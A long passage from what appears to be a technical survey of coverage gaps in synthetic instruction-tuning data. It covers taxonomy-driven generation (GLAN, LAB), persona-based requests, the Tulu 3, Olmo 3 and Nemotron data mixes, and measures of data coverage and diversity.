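Gong and colleagues then tried to fix the differences by describing the desired behaviour in the prompt. For each target, they used GPT-4o to generate 100 dialogues with the original prompt and 100 with a revised one. The revised prompts improved some results. For example, patients began to recover 38% of the way through the dialogue rather than 26%, compared with 56% in ESConv. The score for the balance of counsellor strategies rose only from 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.89 in ESConv.

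The prompt also did little to improve responsiveness, measured as how much a counsellor's emotion helps to predict the patient's next state once the patient's current state and the stage of the conversation are known. This rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, compared with 0.019 in ESConv. Three newer models did no better, and none closed even 15% of that gap. A prompt can specify an overall plan for a conversation, such as a later recovery, but it seems much harder to prompt a model to make one turn depend on the last. A missing topic is easier to fix than this lack of responsiveness.

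### Whether a second teacher would help

Using two teacher models might fill some gaps if they leave out different things. Mehri and colleagues tried this with their simulators, choosing one of two models at random for each conversation. The JS divergence of such a mixture should be no higher than the average for its members, so the useful comparison is with the better member. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding, an improvement on 0.246 for Gemini alone, but their writing score barely changed, at 0.459 compared with 0.466. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model worsened the scores on both tasks, with coding going from 0.297 to 0.346. Where a second model helped, the gains were small, and many of the simulators behaved much like one another.

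Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give a broader reason to expect overlap. They chose 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They turned the answers into vectors and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

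The team also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and selected the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if each model had a distinct style. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' outputs as possible explanations, but they did not test either.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarities need a better baseline. The original baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request will score much higher even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief.

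Schaeffer's team measured the similarity of paired answers that had different ideas, using answers shared by Jiang's team. The median similarity was 0.70 when a model labelled the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method separated them. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method. Jiang's team had found a rate two to three times as high, 61.2%, among all same-request pairs, even with min-p, a word-sampling method designed to add variety. The critics accept that the residual effect among pairs with different ideas is real, though much smaller than the original baseline suggested.

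Neither team has a human baseline, so nobody knows how much of the residual is specific to models. Many people would also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they left the submissions out because they suspected that models had written most of them.

They also dispute the claim that the metaphors for time fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When they had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread across many other rare metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it exaggerates the lack of variety. Still, a 90% share for one idea is more discouraging than two clusters would be for anyone hoping that a second teacher model will add new ideas.

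The results for rare ideas are more encouraging. The 43 models produced 144 different comparisons for time, and 66 of those came only from one model that answered with brainstormed lists. A teacher that writes a skill list may likewise produce more of its rarer ideas than it would in a single answer. Both papers study answers rather than requests, and neither team asked models for a skill list. The analogy is still fairly close, because a skill list is itself an answer to an open-ended request.

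The two teams also disagree about what could increase variety. As Schaeffer and colleagues quote it, *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", partly because min-p had so little effect. Another version of the paper is milder, describing training as one part of a broader approach and the unrelated answers as only a sense of scale, not a matched baseline.

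The critics reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since they doubt that min-p increases variety. They tried five rewordings of the request on 12 topics and 15 models. In the strongest, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of how many directions the answers vary in, from 13.8 to 44.8. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

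The number of ideas did not clearly rise. A count that gives less weight to rare ideas went from 3.3 with the plain request to 4.0 with the poet, a change that could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also grew from 20% to around 40%, which makes any count less reliable. Rewording a prompt therefore seems to improve balance by spreading answers more evenly over ideas that the models already produced, but it is still unclear whether it also improves coverage.

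### What happens over repeated rounds

Many pipelines use their own output as examples for the next round, as Self-Instruct did. Rare requests can then disappear by chance. Suppose each round produces 500 requests, which replace the previous round's and keep the same proportions apart from random variation. A kind of request that starts as 1 in 500 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch and about a 73% chance of disappearing by the fifth. Once it has gone, no examples remain to bring it back. Requests disappear faster if models favour their most probable outputs, because rare requests then tend to become rarer every round.

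Developers can prevent outright loss by keeping the original data and adding to it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* tests this approach on instruction data, mostly mathematics and science problems. In each of five rounds, the current model writes new problems and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checks the answers. The pipeline adds 500 of these problems to the data collected so far and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the whole set.

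The researchers kept all the human-written problems and added 2,500 new ones generated with the Self-Instruct method. For all five models they tested, average accuracy was slightly lower than with the human-written problems alone, by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, even though the new problems had checked answers. Average accuracy also hides changes in separate skills. For example, Llama-3-8B improved on problems about data and money but got worse at algebra and scheduling.

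Training on a model's own output doesn't always make such imbalances grow. The paper cites Roe and colleagues (2026), who found that repeated rounds of such training mostly leave a model's behavioural traits stable.

The proposed remedy, called KITE, changes how the pipeline writes and selects problems. It first estimates which skills the model is weak at from its wrong answers, and asks for new problems that need those skills. It then makes unlikely words more likely as the model writes. If $q(v)$ is the model's probability for word $v$ and $r(v)$ is that word's rank, with 1 for the most probable, the new probability is

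$$q'(v) \propto q(v)\, r(v)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value the researchers used, the tenth most likely word gains a factor of about 5.6 relative to the first. Finally, KITE has the model answer each of 2,000 candidate problems ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability. It discards the 20% of problems with the least disagreement, because they are too easy or the model is confidently wrong about them, and the 20% with the most, because they are probably too hard for the model to be useful. The 500 new problems come from the rest.

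KITE had the best average for all five models. With Llama-3-8B it reached 45.2%, compared with 44.6% for the human problems alone and 43.9% for Self-Instruct. Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing problems by weak skill, because the average fell to 43.2% without that step, slightly below the starting model. Removing the boost to unlikely words lowered it only to 44.9%. When the researchers continued to nine rounds with another model, accuracy kept rising, though by less each round.

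These results measure accuracy and don't show directly whether the problems became less varied. A separate experiment measured variety more directly, but it used Wikipedia text instead of problems. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Ordinary sampling produced mostly low-perplexity text, even at a setting meant to make it more random, while the perplexity of KITE's text had a spread more like that of human writing. The model got steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia text over five rounds of training on the ordinary synthetic text, but stayed about the same when trained on KITE's.

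KITE is better suited to strengthening known skills than to finding missing ones. Its list of skills comes from a model that tags each training problem with the skills it needs, so KITE can't identify a weakness in a skill that no training problem requires. Discarding the problems with the most disagreement could also remove unfamiliar kinds of request. The researchers did not estimate mastery of the listed skills again after using KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak ones caught up.

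## Taxonomies planned in advance: GLAN and LAB

In 2024 two teams tried to avoid gaps by listing topics and skills before writing the requests. GLAN, from Microsoft, follows the structure of formal education. LAB, from IBM, uses a tree of tasks that people build by hand.

### GLAN: from a field to a homework question

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, first asked GPT-4 to list all fields of human knowledge and capabilities and divide them into sub-fields and disciplines. Human annotators then voted on whether to keep each item. Removing a field also removed everything below it. This left 126 disciplines.

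GPT-4 did nearly all the planning from there. Acting as an education expert in each discipline, it listed the subjects a student should learn. Because one list might leave some out, the team repeated the request ten times per discipline and got 100 to 200 subjects on average. GPT-4 then wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.

To make an exercise, the pipeline picked one or two sessions from a syllabus and up to five of their concepts, and had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 write a homework question that used them. A single session with five concepts allows 31 different selections. Two such sessions allow another 575 that draw on both:

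$$\sum_{i=2}^{5}\left[\binom{10}{i} - 2\binom{5}{i}\right] = 575.$$

GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The team generated 10 million pairs this way, then removed any that contained questions from its benchmarks.

Housing is one of the 126 disciplines, so the taxonomy covers the topic of the tenant's lease dispute. GPT-4 might list residential tenancies as a subject, devote a session to ending a tenancy, and name notice periods and fixed terms as concepts. The homework question might then ask how much notice a landlord must give under a fixed-term tenancy and under a monthly one. A model trained on the answer would learn something useful to the tenant. But the tenant pasted in a clause and an email and wanted to know whether they agreed. The homework question includes no documents, so it may not teach the model to compare them.

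The annotators checked only the top of this tree. From 126 disciplines, GPT-4 generated about 19,000 subjects, 380,000 class sessions and 1.9 million key concepts, if we take the midpoints of the reported ranges. Li and colleagues describe human editing as a way to ensure completeness, but the annotators were asked to keep or remove what GPT-4 had suggested. The team notes that people could add disciplines by hand but doesn't report adding any.

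The resulting list is uneven. In the table of results by discipline, the tobacco industry and the pulp and paper industry have their own rows, but cardiology and oncology do not. American and European history have rows alongside history in general, but no other region's history does. These omissions show that the annotators' vote did not guarantee a sensible set of branches. The data may still cover cardiology, which GPT-4 could well have listed as a subject within medicine.

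Planning still has an advantage over sampling because a planned list can include topics that few people ask about. GLAN, for example, has a discipline for shipbuilding. Anyone who notices a gap can also add a discipline and generate data for it without regenerating the rest.

### What the GLAN model learned

Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small base model, on the 10 million pairs. Its score rose from 43.4% to 80.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 28.0% to 48.8% on the coding test HumanEval. The researchers used none of the training questions that come with such benchmarks.

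The gains were much more uneven on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The score for science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 52.0% to 60.1%, while the scores for humanities, social sciences and the remaining subjects each fell by about 1.5 points. Missing topics probably don't explain the falls, because humanities make up about 16% of GLAN's disciplines. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning helps with science questions but can introduce errors in questions that mostly need recall. The scoring method may also have contributed, since the team read GLAN's choices from its written answers, while earlier work mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to each option.

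A set of 218 human-written instructions offers some evidence of how GLAN handles less academic requests. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers out of ten, and GLAN beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned model by 1.4 points on average. It led by 2.4 points on mathematics but trailed by 1.3 on common sense and 3.0 on entertainment. The last two results are weak evidence because they come from only about nine and five requests, but the overall pattern is what one would expect from a model trained on homework questions.

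The team considered such tests too narrow and built its own, with 50 questions for each of the 126 disciplines. GLAN did better than three comparable open models and worse than GPT-4. The test can reveal disciplines in which the model is weak, and the team names American history, divinity and radiology among them. Like any check against the taxonomy that generated the data, it can't reveal disciplines that the taxonomy left out.

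Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the journal version of *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* that they evaluated GLAN mainly on exam-style benchmarks. The original paper describes the data as mostly single questions with answers, and leaves multi-turn conversations and long documents for later work.

### LAB: a tree drawn by hand

*LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) leaves more of the planning to people. Its tree has three main branches. The knowledge branch holds documents such as textbooks and technical manuals, sorted by domain. Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, linguistic ability and reasoning, which LAB teaches from existing public datasets. Compositional skills combine knowledge with foundational skills. To add a task, a person creates a leaf at the end of a branch and attaches one to three worked examples.

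LAB uses a tree mainly to address a weakness in methods like Self-Instruct, which show the teacher a random mix of examples. Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that this mix resembles an average request and leads the teacher to write more of what it already writes most often. LAB takes its examples from one leaf at a time, so each task gets its share of coverage.

One of LAB's compositional skills is writing a company-wide email about last quarter's performance and the outlook for the coming year. This requires a formal style, basic arithmetic and some understanding of revenue and profit. A person might write an example in which a manager supplies the figures and asks for the email. The teacher model, an open model called Mixtral, then receives the name of the task and an example, with instructions to write diverse questions in the same style and format.

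Mixtral then discards questions that are irrelevant, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer. It writes responses to the rest, using one prompt for precise answers and another for creative ones, and rates each response from 1 to 3. A correct answer without explanation gets a 2, and a 3 requires a "comprehensive and detailed explanation". The question-response pairs that pass become training examples.

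For the knowledge branch, Mixtral also receives source documents and checks that its answers are faithful to them. LAB can therefore cover a subject that the teacher knows little about if someone supplies a manual. Sudalairaj and colleagues point out that GLAN has no source of outside knowledge like this.

If the first filter works as intended, the generated skill data also contain few harmful requests for the model to refuse and few impossible ones for it to recognise. Adding more leaves won't fix this gap, because every leaf goes through the same filter.

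LAB produced about 1.2 million examples, split almost evenly between knowledge and skills. A Mistral 7B model trained on them scored 7.66 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Zephyr, the best earlier model built on the same base, scored 7.34. A 13-billion-parameter version scored 7.23, barely above its closest competitor at 7.20.

Sudalairaj and colleagues used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so these scores are probably a little too high. The rival models also differ from LAB's in their teachers and training methods, not only in their data. They do not report a direct test of the tree, which would train the same model on the same number of examples, generated once from single leaves and once from a random mix.

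### Branches that nobody drew

Sudalairaj and colleagues write that their taxonomy "allows for easily identifying missing tasks". This is true for some tasks. Someone who sees company announcements, job adverts and meeting notes in a branch of workplace writing may notice that it has no letters of condolence. Grouping similar tasks makes such omissions easier to spot than they would be among a million unsorted examples.

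It is much harder to notice a task that doesn't resemble anything on the tree. If the tree sorts requests by subject and type of document, a user message like "that's not what I meant" has no obvious place on it, and there is no empty branch to show that it's missing. Whether anyone notices such a gap depends on what the people inspecting the tree can think of in LAB, and mostly on what GPT-4 could think of in GLAN.

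Li and colleagues repeated their request to GPT-4 for a list of subjects, but this helps only up to a point. Even when further lists stop adding subjects, users may still need something that isn't on the list.

GLAN's academic structure also creates a problem for everyday and emotional requests. GLAN includes psychology, psychiatry and social work, so its data probably mention grief. But a homework question on grief might ask the student to compare two theories of mourning, and someone whose father has just died and who can't face the funeral needs a different kind of answer. Knowing both theories could even make a model's answer to that person worse.

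GLAN combines concepts from at most two sessions of one syllabus, so it never deliberately joins two disciplines, which is a weakness for multi-step requests. A person planning a move might need help with a tenancy agreement, a budget and a child's new school in one conversation. GLAN may cover each topic separately but give the model no practice in handling them together. LAB's compositional branch is better suited to such requests, provided someone thinks of the combination.

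### Changing who asks

Developers can also vary requests by keeping the task fixed and changing the person who asks. They give the teacher model a persona, a short description of an imagined user, along with an instruction such as "create a coding problem". *Polypersona* (2025) describes the best-known collection, Persona Hub, as containing 1 billion personas that Tencent AI Lab curated from web data.

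*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes using about 250,000 of these personas to generate requests for mathematics, coding and precise instruction following, which means obeying rules such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". A persona might be a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. The personas changed the setting of each problem, but the team had already chosen the skills.

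When the team left out all the persona data, its 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. The coding and competition maths scores fell by one or two points. The report also lists GSM8K among the scores that dropped, but its table shows a slight rise, from 76.2% to 76.8%. The fall on IFEval is large enough to account for the whole drop in the average of the twelve scores.

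This is good evidence that targeted data can teach a specific skill. It is weaker evidence about the effect of personas, because the team did not compare the persona data with an equal number of requests generated without personas. The 25 types of rule in the persona data also came from IFEval, so the model practised the same categories that the test measured.

Personas can also misrepresent real users. *DeepPersona* (2025), which proposes a method for generating more detailed personas, describes current synthetic ones as often shallow and lacking the diversity of real people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) calls reliably generating personas for a target population a critical challenge. Both papers mainly address simulating people, but the problem also affects training data. If most personas are little more than a job title, the requests generated from them will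 probably be about the job.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, try to make the user more specific. They have a model read a web document and imagine who might be reading it and why that person would want help. In their example, an article on thyroid samples leads to a medical researcher who wants to design a diagnostic tool. They produced a million requests this way.

Zhu and colleagues' choice of examples and their filter both favour that kind of user. They collected 1.92 million conversations, kept 690,000 after cleaning, and scored the opening requests on seven criteria, including specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Only the 29,000 requests that met all seven became examples for the generator. They then discarded synthetic requests that met fewer than three. The same article could have produced a frightened patient's question about whether a lump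 in the neck is cancer, but that question might well have scored too low to be kept.

### How recent open recipes choose their requests

Developers who publish their training recipes now tend to combine all these sources. Tulu 3 is a useful starting point because its report, published in November 2024, gives the number of requests from each dataset. Its instruction-tuning set has 939,344 in total:

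| Source of the requests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with personas | 284,919 | 30.3% |
| Logged conversations (WildChat) | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Chat requests by volunteers and expert annotators | 16,632 | 1.8% |
| Other datasets, including maths, code, safety and languages | 537,793 | 57.3% |

The last group mixes human-written and generated material, so the total human share isn't clear. Mathematics and coding together make up 51% of the set.

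The team began by training a model on its older Tulu 2 data and comparing it with the best available models. Where the model lagged on a skill, the team looked for public datasets and generated requests to "fill any gaps". This explicitly checks for missing skills, but only those that have a benchmark. The seven core skills were knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety. Comforting someone or checking a document against an email would at best fall under general chat.

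The team also kept a second set of benchmarks that it did not look at during development, which was a good precaution against tuning the data to particular tests. However, these hidden benchmarks measure the same skills as the visible ones, except for safety, which they don't test. They therefore can't show whether the team left a skill off its list.

Training without WildChat's logged conversations, but with the targeted data, lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 12.4% to 7.5%. Most other scores fell slightly, but the safety score rose from 93.1% to 95.2%. The team concluded that diverse real-world data are important, though removing WildChat also made the training set about a tenth smaller.

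Broad labels can make such a mix look more complete than it is. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of open training sets, sorts Tulu 3's data into nine groups, one of them called "reasoning". The three datasets in that group contain 134,312 requests, and *Tulu 3* classifies all three as mathematics. Someone who saw only the group names might assume the model had also practised reasoning about contracts or arguments.

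For the institute's later model, Olmo 3, the team added data for calling software tools, new requests for science and instruction following, and more chat requests from WildChat (*Olmo 3*, 2025). According to counts reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the new mix has 302,406 WildChat requests, three times as many as Tulu 3. Persona-generated maths and coding stayed almost the same, at 254,936. Tool use, which had no category in Tulu 3, has 227,579 requests. It was not one of Tulu 3's seven core skills, and adding more data for those seven would not have shown that it was missing.

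NVIDIA's Nemotron models have moved in the same direction. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (August 2025), NVIDIA took conversational requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and two other datasets, and varied some of the requests using random personas. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) described a new emphasis on tasks that take several steps or turns.

The much larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) goes further with multi-turn conversations. It takes opening requests from WildChat and the chatbot comparison site LMArena, then has a model play the user in later turns, following hand-written strategies such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new situation. Some of the assistant's earlier replies are deliberately mediocre, so that the trained model learns to recover from them. This addresses the gap that LIMA reported in a model trained only on single exchanges,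 although the simulated user's behaviour still depends on which strategies the developers thought of.

The team also looked for gaps in its data for command-line tasks. It adapted one portion from existing maths and coding data, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 generate tasks for situations "not well-represented in existing benchmarks". The final set has about 370,000 conversations. The developers treated the benchmarks themselves as incomplete, which Tulu 3's method of finding lagging skills did not allow. But a model again generated the additional situations, and the report includes no measure of how many remain uncovered.

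For the safety data, the team started with about 45,000 English examples and translated them into six languages, keeping roughly 15,000 in each after filtering. The resulting 135,000 examples train the model in more languages, but any kind of request missing from the English set is also missing from the translations.

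## How coverage has been measured

To find out which kinds of request are missing from a dataset, a developer has to measure what it contains, because counts of requests by source, like those in the Tulu 3 report, don't show this. Researchers have not settled on a way to measure it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, found no widely accepted measure of diversity for instruction data. Some researchers label each request and count the labels, while others measure distances between texts. More recent methods use a language model's internal activations, either by identifying the features that a text activates or by finding the main directions in which the activations vary.

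### Counting labels

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT read each request and name the intentions behind it, with no fixed list to choose from. They then scored each dataset by the share of all known tags that it contains. If $T$ is the full set of tags and $T_D$ is the set found in dataset $D$, the score is

$$\frac{|T_D|}{|T|}.$$

The team calls this diversity, but a share of a reference set is a measure of coverage.

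The team built the reference set from a collection of open datasets, for which ChatGPT produced more than 100,000 distinct tags. The team dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Merging different spellings and close synonyms reduced these to 6,587. Finally, the team joined tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

The frequency filter removed over 91% of the tags. Many of these must have been rewordings of common ones, but filtering before merging puts rare skills at a disadvantage. If ChatGPT described the skill of checking a summary against its source in five different ways, 15 times each, the filter would delete all five tags before the merging step could combine them, even though the skill occurs 75 times.

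GPT-4 judged the tags to be correct for 96.1% of the requests it checked. This figure doesn't account for tags that ChatGPT should have assigned but didn't, and Lu and colleagues suspect there are some.

To test whether the score matters for training, the team built sets of 6,000 examples with the same average number of tags per request but different tag coverage. Models trained on sets with higher coverage generally did better on the chat test MT-Bench, but their results plateaued between 50% and 90% coverage. A random sample of 6,000 examples covered 71.9% of the tags, so on this evidence a developer who samples at random from a broad pool would gain little by raising coverage to 90%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the plateau occurs because some tags add more than others. For example, "software development" and "C++ programming" overlap far more than either does with "information retrieval".

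*CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses labels fixed in advance. Its Cognition-Domain-Task framework labels each request with the mental ability it needs, its subject domain and the kind of task. The 18 abilities, 33 domains and 16 tasks make 9,504 possible combinations.

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological account of human intelligence. Mo and colleagues started with 82 narrow abilities and removed those that depend on the senses, memory, speed or subject knowledge. They then added a few that matter for language models, such as breaking a problem into parts, and split one broad ability into three. The domains and tasks come mostly from earlier work on language models.

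Coverage is the share of the 9,504 combinations that a dataset contains. Balance is the Shannon entropy of the combinations, where $p(t)$ is the share of the dataset with combination $t$:

$$\text{balance} = -\sum_{t} p(t)\log p(t).$$

Here is how both methods might label a dataset of four requests:

| Request | Tags in the style of InsTag | Ability, domain and task |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the sea | creative writing, poetry | creativity, literature, generation |
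| Write a poem about winter | creative writing, poetry | creativity, literature, generation |
| Summarise an article on inflation | summarization, economics | concept abstraction, economics, summarization |
| Summarise a court judgment | summarization, law | concept abstraction, law, summarization |

If the full set of tags is these five plus translation, debugging and document comparison, the dataset contains five of the eight, so its tag coverage is 62.5%.

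For the second method, suppose the framework has only the labels in the last column. Two abilities, three domains and two tasks make 12 possible combinations. The dataset contains three of them, so coverage is 25%, even though every label appears at least once. One combination accounts for half the requests and the other two for a quarter each, so the balance is 1.5 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

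Adding the tenant's question about whether a landlord's email describes a lease clause correctly raises tag coverage to 75% if ChatGPT tags it as law and document comparison. The small framework has no task for comparing documents, so the labelling model might label it as summarization. The question would then have the same combination as the court judgment, and coverage under that framework would stay at 25%.

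The full framework is better in this case because one of its 16 tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But none of the tasks resembles comforting someone, so a dataset with no requests for comfort could still score 100%.

The balance score has a different weakness because it also depends on how many combinations a dataset contains. A dataset split evenly among three combinations scores 1.58 bits. A dataset with half its requests in one combination and the rest spread evenly over 99 others is much more lopsided but scores 4.31 bits.

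Labelling errors can also distort measured coverage. Mo and colleagues had GPT-4o label about 49,000 requests, then trained smaller models to do the same. On held-out requests, the smaller models matched GPT-4o on 93.1% of the abilities, 81.2% of the domains and 80.9% of the tasks. If the errors are independent, all three labels match for only about 61% of requests. In a large dataset, errors probably make coverage look higher than it is, since one mislabelled request is enough to make a missing combination appear covered.

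The team compared eight public datasets by coverage, balance and the AlpacaEval scores of models trained on them. Datasets with higher coverage and balance generally produced better models. However, the labels describe only the requests, not the quality of the answers. Alpaca-GPT4, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions had similar coverage and balance, but models trained on them had very different AlpacaEval scores. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the answers, which GPT-4 wrote for Alpaca-GPT4 and weaker models wrote for the other two. Better answers could also explain part of the overall trend, and eight datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

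Another experiment used the labels to choose training data from a single pool of about 270,000 examples. The procedure goes through the combinations repeatedly, taking one example of each, until it has 20% of the pool. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks for two base models:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.0 | 54.6 |
| Random 20% | 42.7 | 54.7 |
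| 20% chosen with InsTag | 43.0 | 54.6 |
| 20% chosen with the framework | 44.3 | 55.5 |
| The whole pool | 43.8 | 54.5 |

The framework came first with both models, and using a fifth of the data worked slightly better than using all of it. But the differences are small, particularly for Mistral. With Llama, more than half of the lead over random choice comes from one benchmark, a set of Chinese exams. All the benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, so the experiment can't show whether broader coverage produces a better assistant for the tenant.

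Mo and colleagues got a larger gain when they chose training data for specific tests. They labelled up to 200 validation questions for each of three tests and chose training examples with the same combinations of labels. The average score was 45.4, compared with 43.2 for randomly chosen examples and 44.9 for the whole pool. This approach works when the developer already has examples of what users will need, but a coverage gap makes those examples hard to get.

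### Distances between texts

An embedding model turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Researchers can then measure how spread out a dataset is without choosing any labels. The most common measure is the average distance between pairs of texts:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for text $i$ and $d$ is a distance, often based on the angle between two vectors.

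A dataset can have a high average distance between pairs of vectors and still have a large gap in coverage. For example, if the vectors were points on a line from 0 to 1, putting half at each end, with none in between, would give an average distance of about 0.5, compared with about 0.33 for points spread evenly along the line.

In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) embedded a large pool of instructions and used t-SNE to arrange the vectors on a flat map. They divided the map into a 500 × 500 grid and measured a dataset's coverage by how many cells its instructions occupy, so empty cells show gaps. In their training experiments, this count and a measure of how much a model learns from each example together explained over 70% of the variation in the trained models' loss.

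An occupied cell shows that the dataset has examples in that part of the map, but an empty cell doesn't identify what is missing. Someone has to read examples from the pool that fall in that cell, and the pool may have none. Areas on the map are also hard to interpret, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve the sizes of regions. A popular topic can occupy hundreds of cells, while a rare but important one occupies two or three.

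Embeddings tend to reflect a text's topic more than the task it describes. The tenant's request would probably fall in a cell already occupied by other questions about leases, so leaving it out would not change the count.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure that uses only the dataset itself. It starts with a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of items, where each item has similarity 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

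$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

One can read this score as the effective number of different items. It is 1 if all $n$ items are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a developer wants to cover ten kinds of request with 90 examples. Dataset A has ten examples of each of nine kinds and none of the tenth, while dataset B has nine examples of every kind. Requests of different kinds have similarity 0. Two requests of the same kind have similarity 0.5 in A, where the writing is more varied, and 0.8 in B. The Vendi Score is about 48 for A and 23 for B, because the greater variety within A's nine kinds more than makes up for the missing tenth.

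*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that give different weights to rare and common items. A version that favours rare items would be more sensitive to kinds of request with only a few examples, although a kind with no examples doesn't affect any of the scores.

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) proposes another measure, NovelSum, which combines distances between examples with information density (roughly, how crowded each region of the data is). NovelSum correlated more closely with the performance of trained models than earlier measures. The experiments used two base models and two chat benchmarks, so the correlation may not hold for other tasks.

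In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested what 21 diversity measures respond to. They used datasets of 10,000 items and changed one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from each other. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. One version of the test used artificial vectors and the other used sentences from Wikipedia.

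No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether the dataset has gained a category or only become more even. Average distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives. Graph Entropy did best on the Wikipedia sentences, where its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

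The results also depend on the embedding model. With one model, average distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness. With another, it was good at detecting evenness but still weak on number. When Su and colleagues switched to embeddings that capture writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in subject matter, as one would expect.

The categories in the Wikipedia test are topics, so a measure that does well on the test can probably detect an added topic. The test doesn't show whether the measure would detect an added skill. The measures don't use the categories, but the researchers needed them to know which order was right.

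### Features inside a model

General-purpose embeddings may ignore differences that matter to the model being trained. Some researchers therefore use a language model's own activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, analyse them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector using a few features from a very large set. For an activation $x$ and a table of weights $W$, the feature values and the reconstructed activation are

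$$z = \text{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zW^{\top},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most feature values at 0. Because so few features are active at once, people can often tell what each one stands for. In one of the autoencoders that Li and colleagues used, one feature responds to questions about robbery, another to cheating in exams, and a third to the word "According".

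To measure coverage, the team first collects a large set of texts relevant to the task, called the anchor set. A feature counts as active in a text if its value exceeds a threshold anywhere in that text. GPT-4o mini then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and judges whether the feature matters for the task. For detecting toxic requests, it would keep robbery and discard "According". If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of relevant features active somewhere in the anchor set, and $F_D$ is the set active somewhere in dataset $D$, then

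$$\text{feature coverage} = \frac{|F_D \cap F_{\text{anchor}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}.$$

If the anchor set activates features for robbery, exam cheating, threats, slurs and stalking, and the training data activate only the first three, coverage is 60% and the missing features are slurs and stalking. Each missing feature comes with a description that a model can use to write new examples, unlike an empty grid cell, which has no name.

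A generator model writes a few candidate examples from a description of a missing feature. The pipeline selects one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then gives both to the generator as a guide for writing more. The pipeline keeps only the new examples that activate the feature strongly enough. Examples written with the contrasting pair activated the missing features more reliably than examples written from a description alone.

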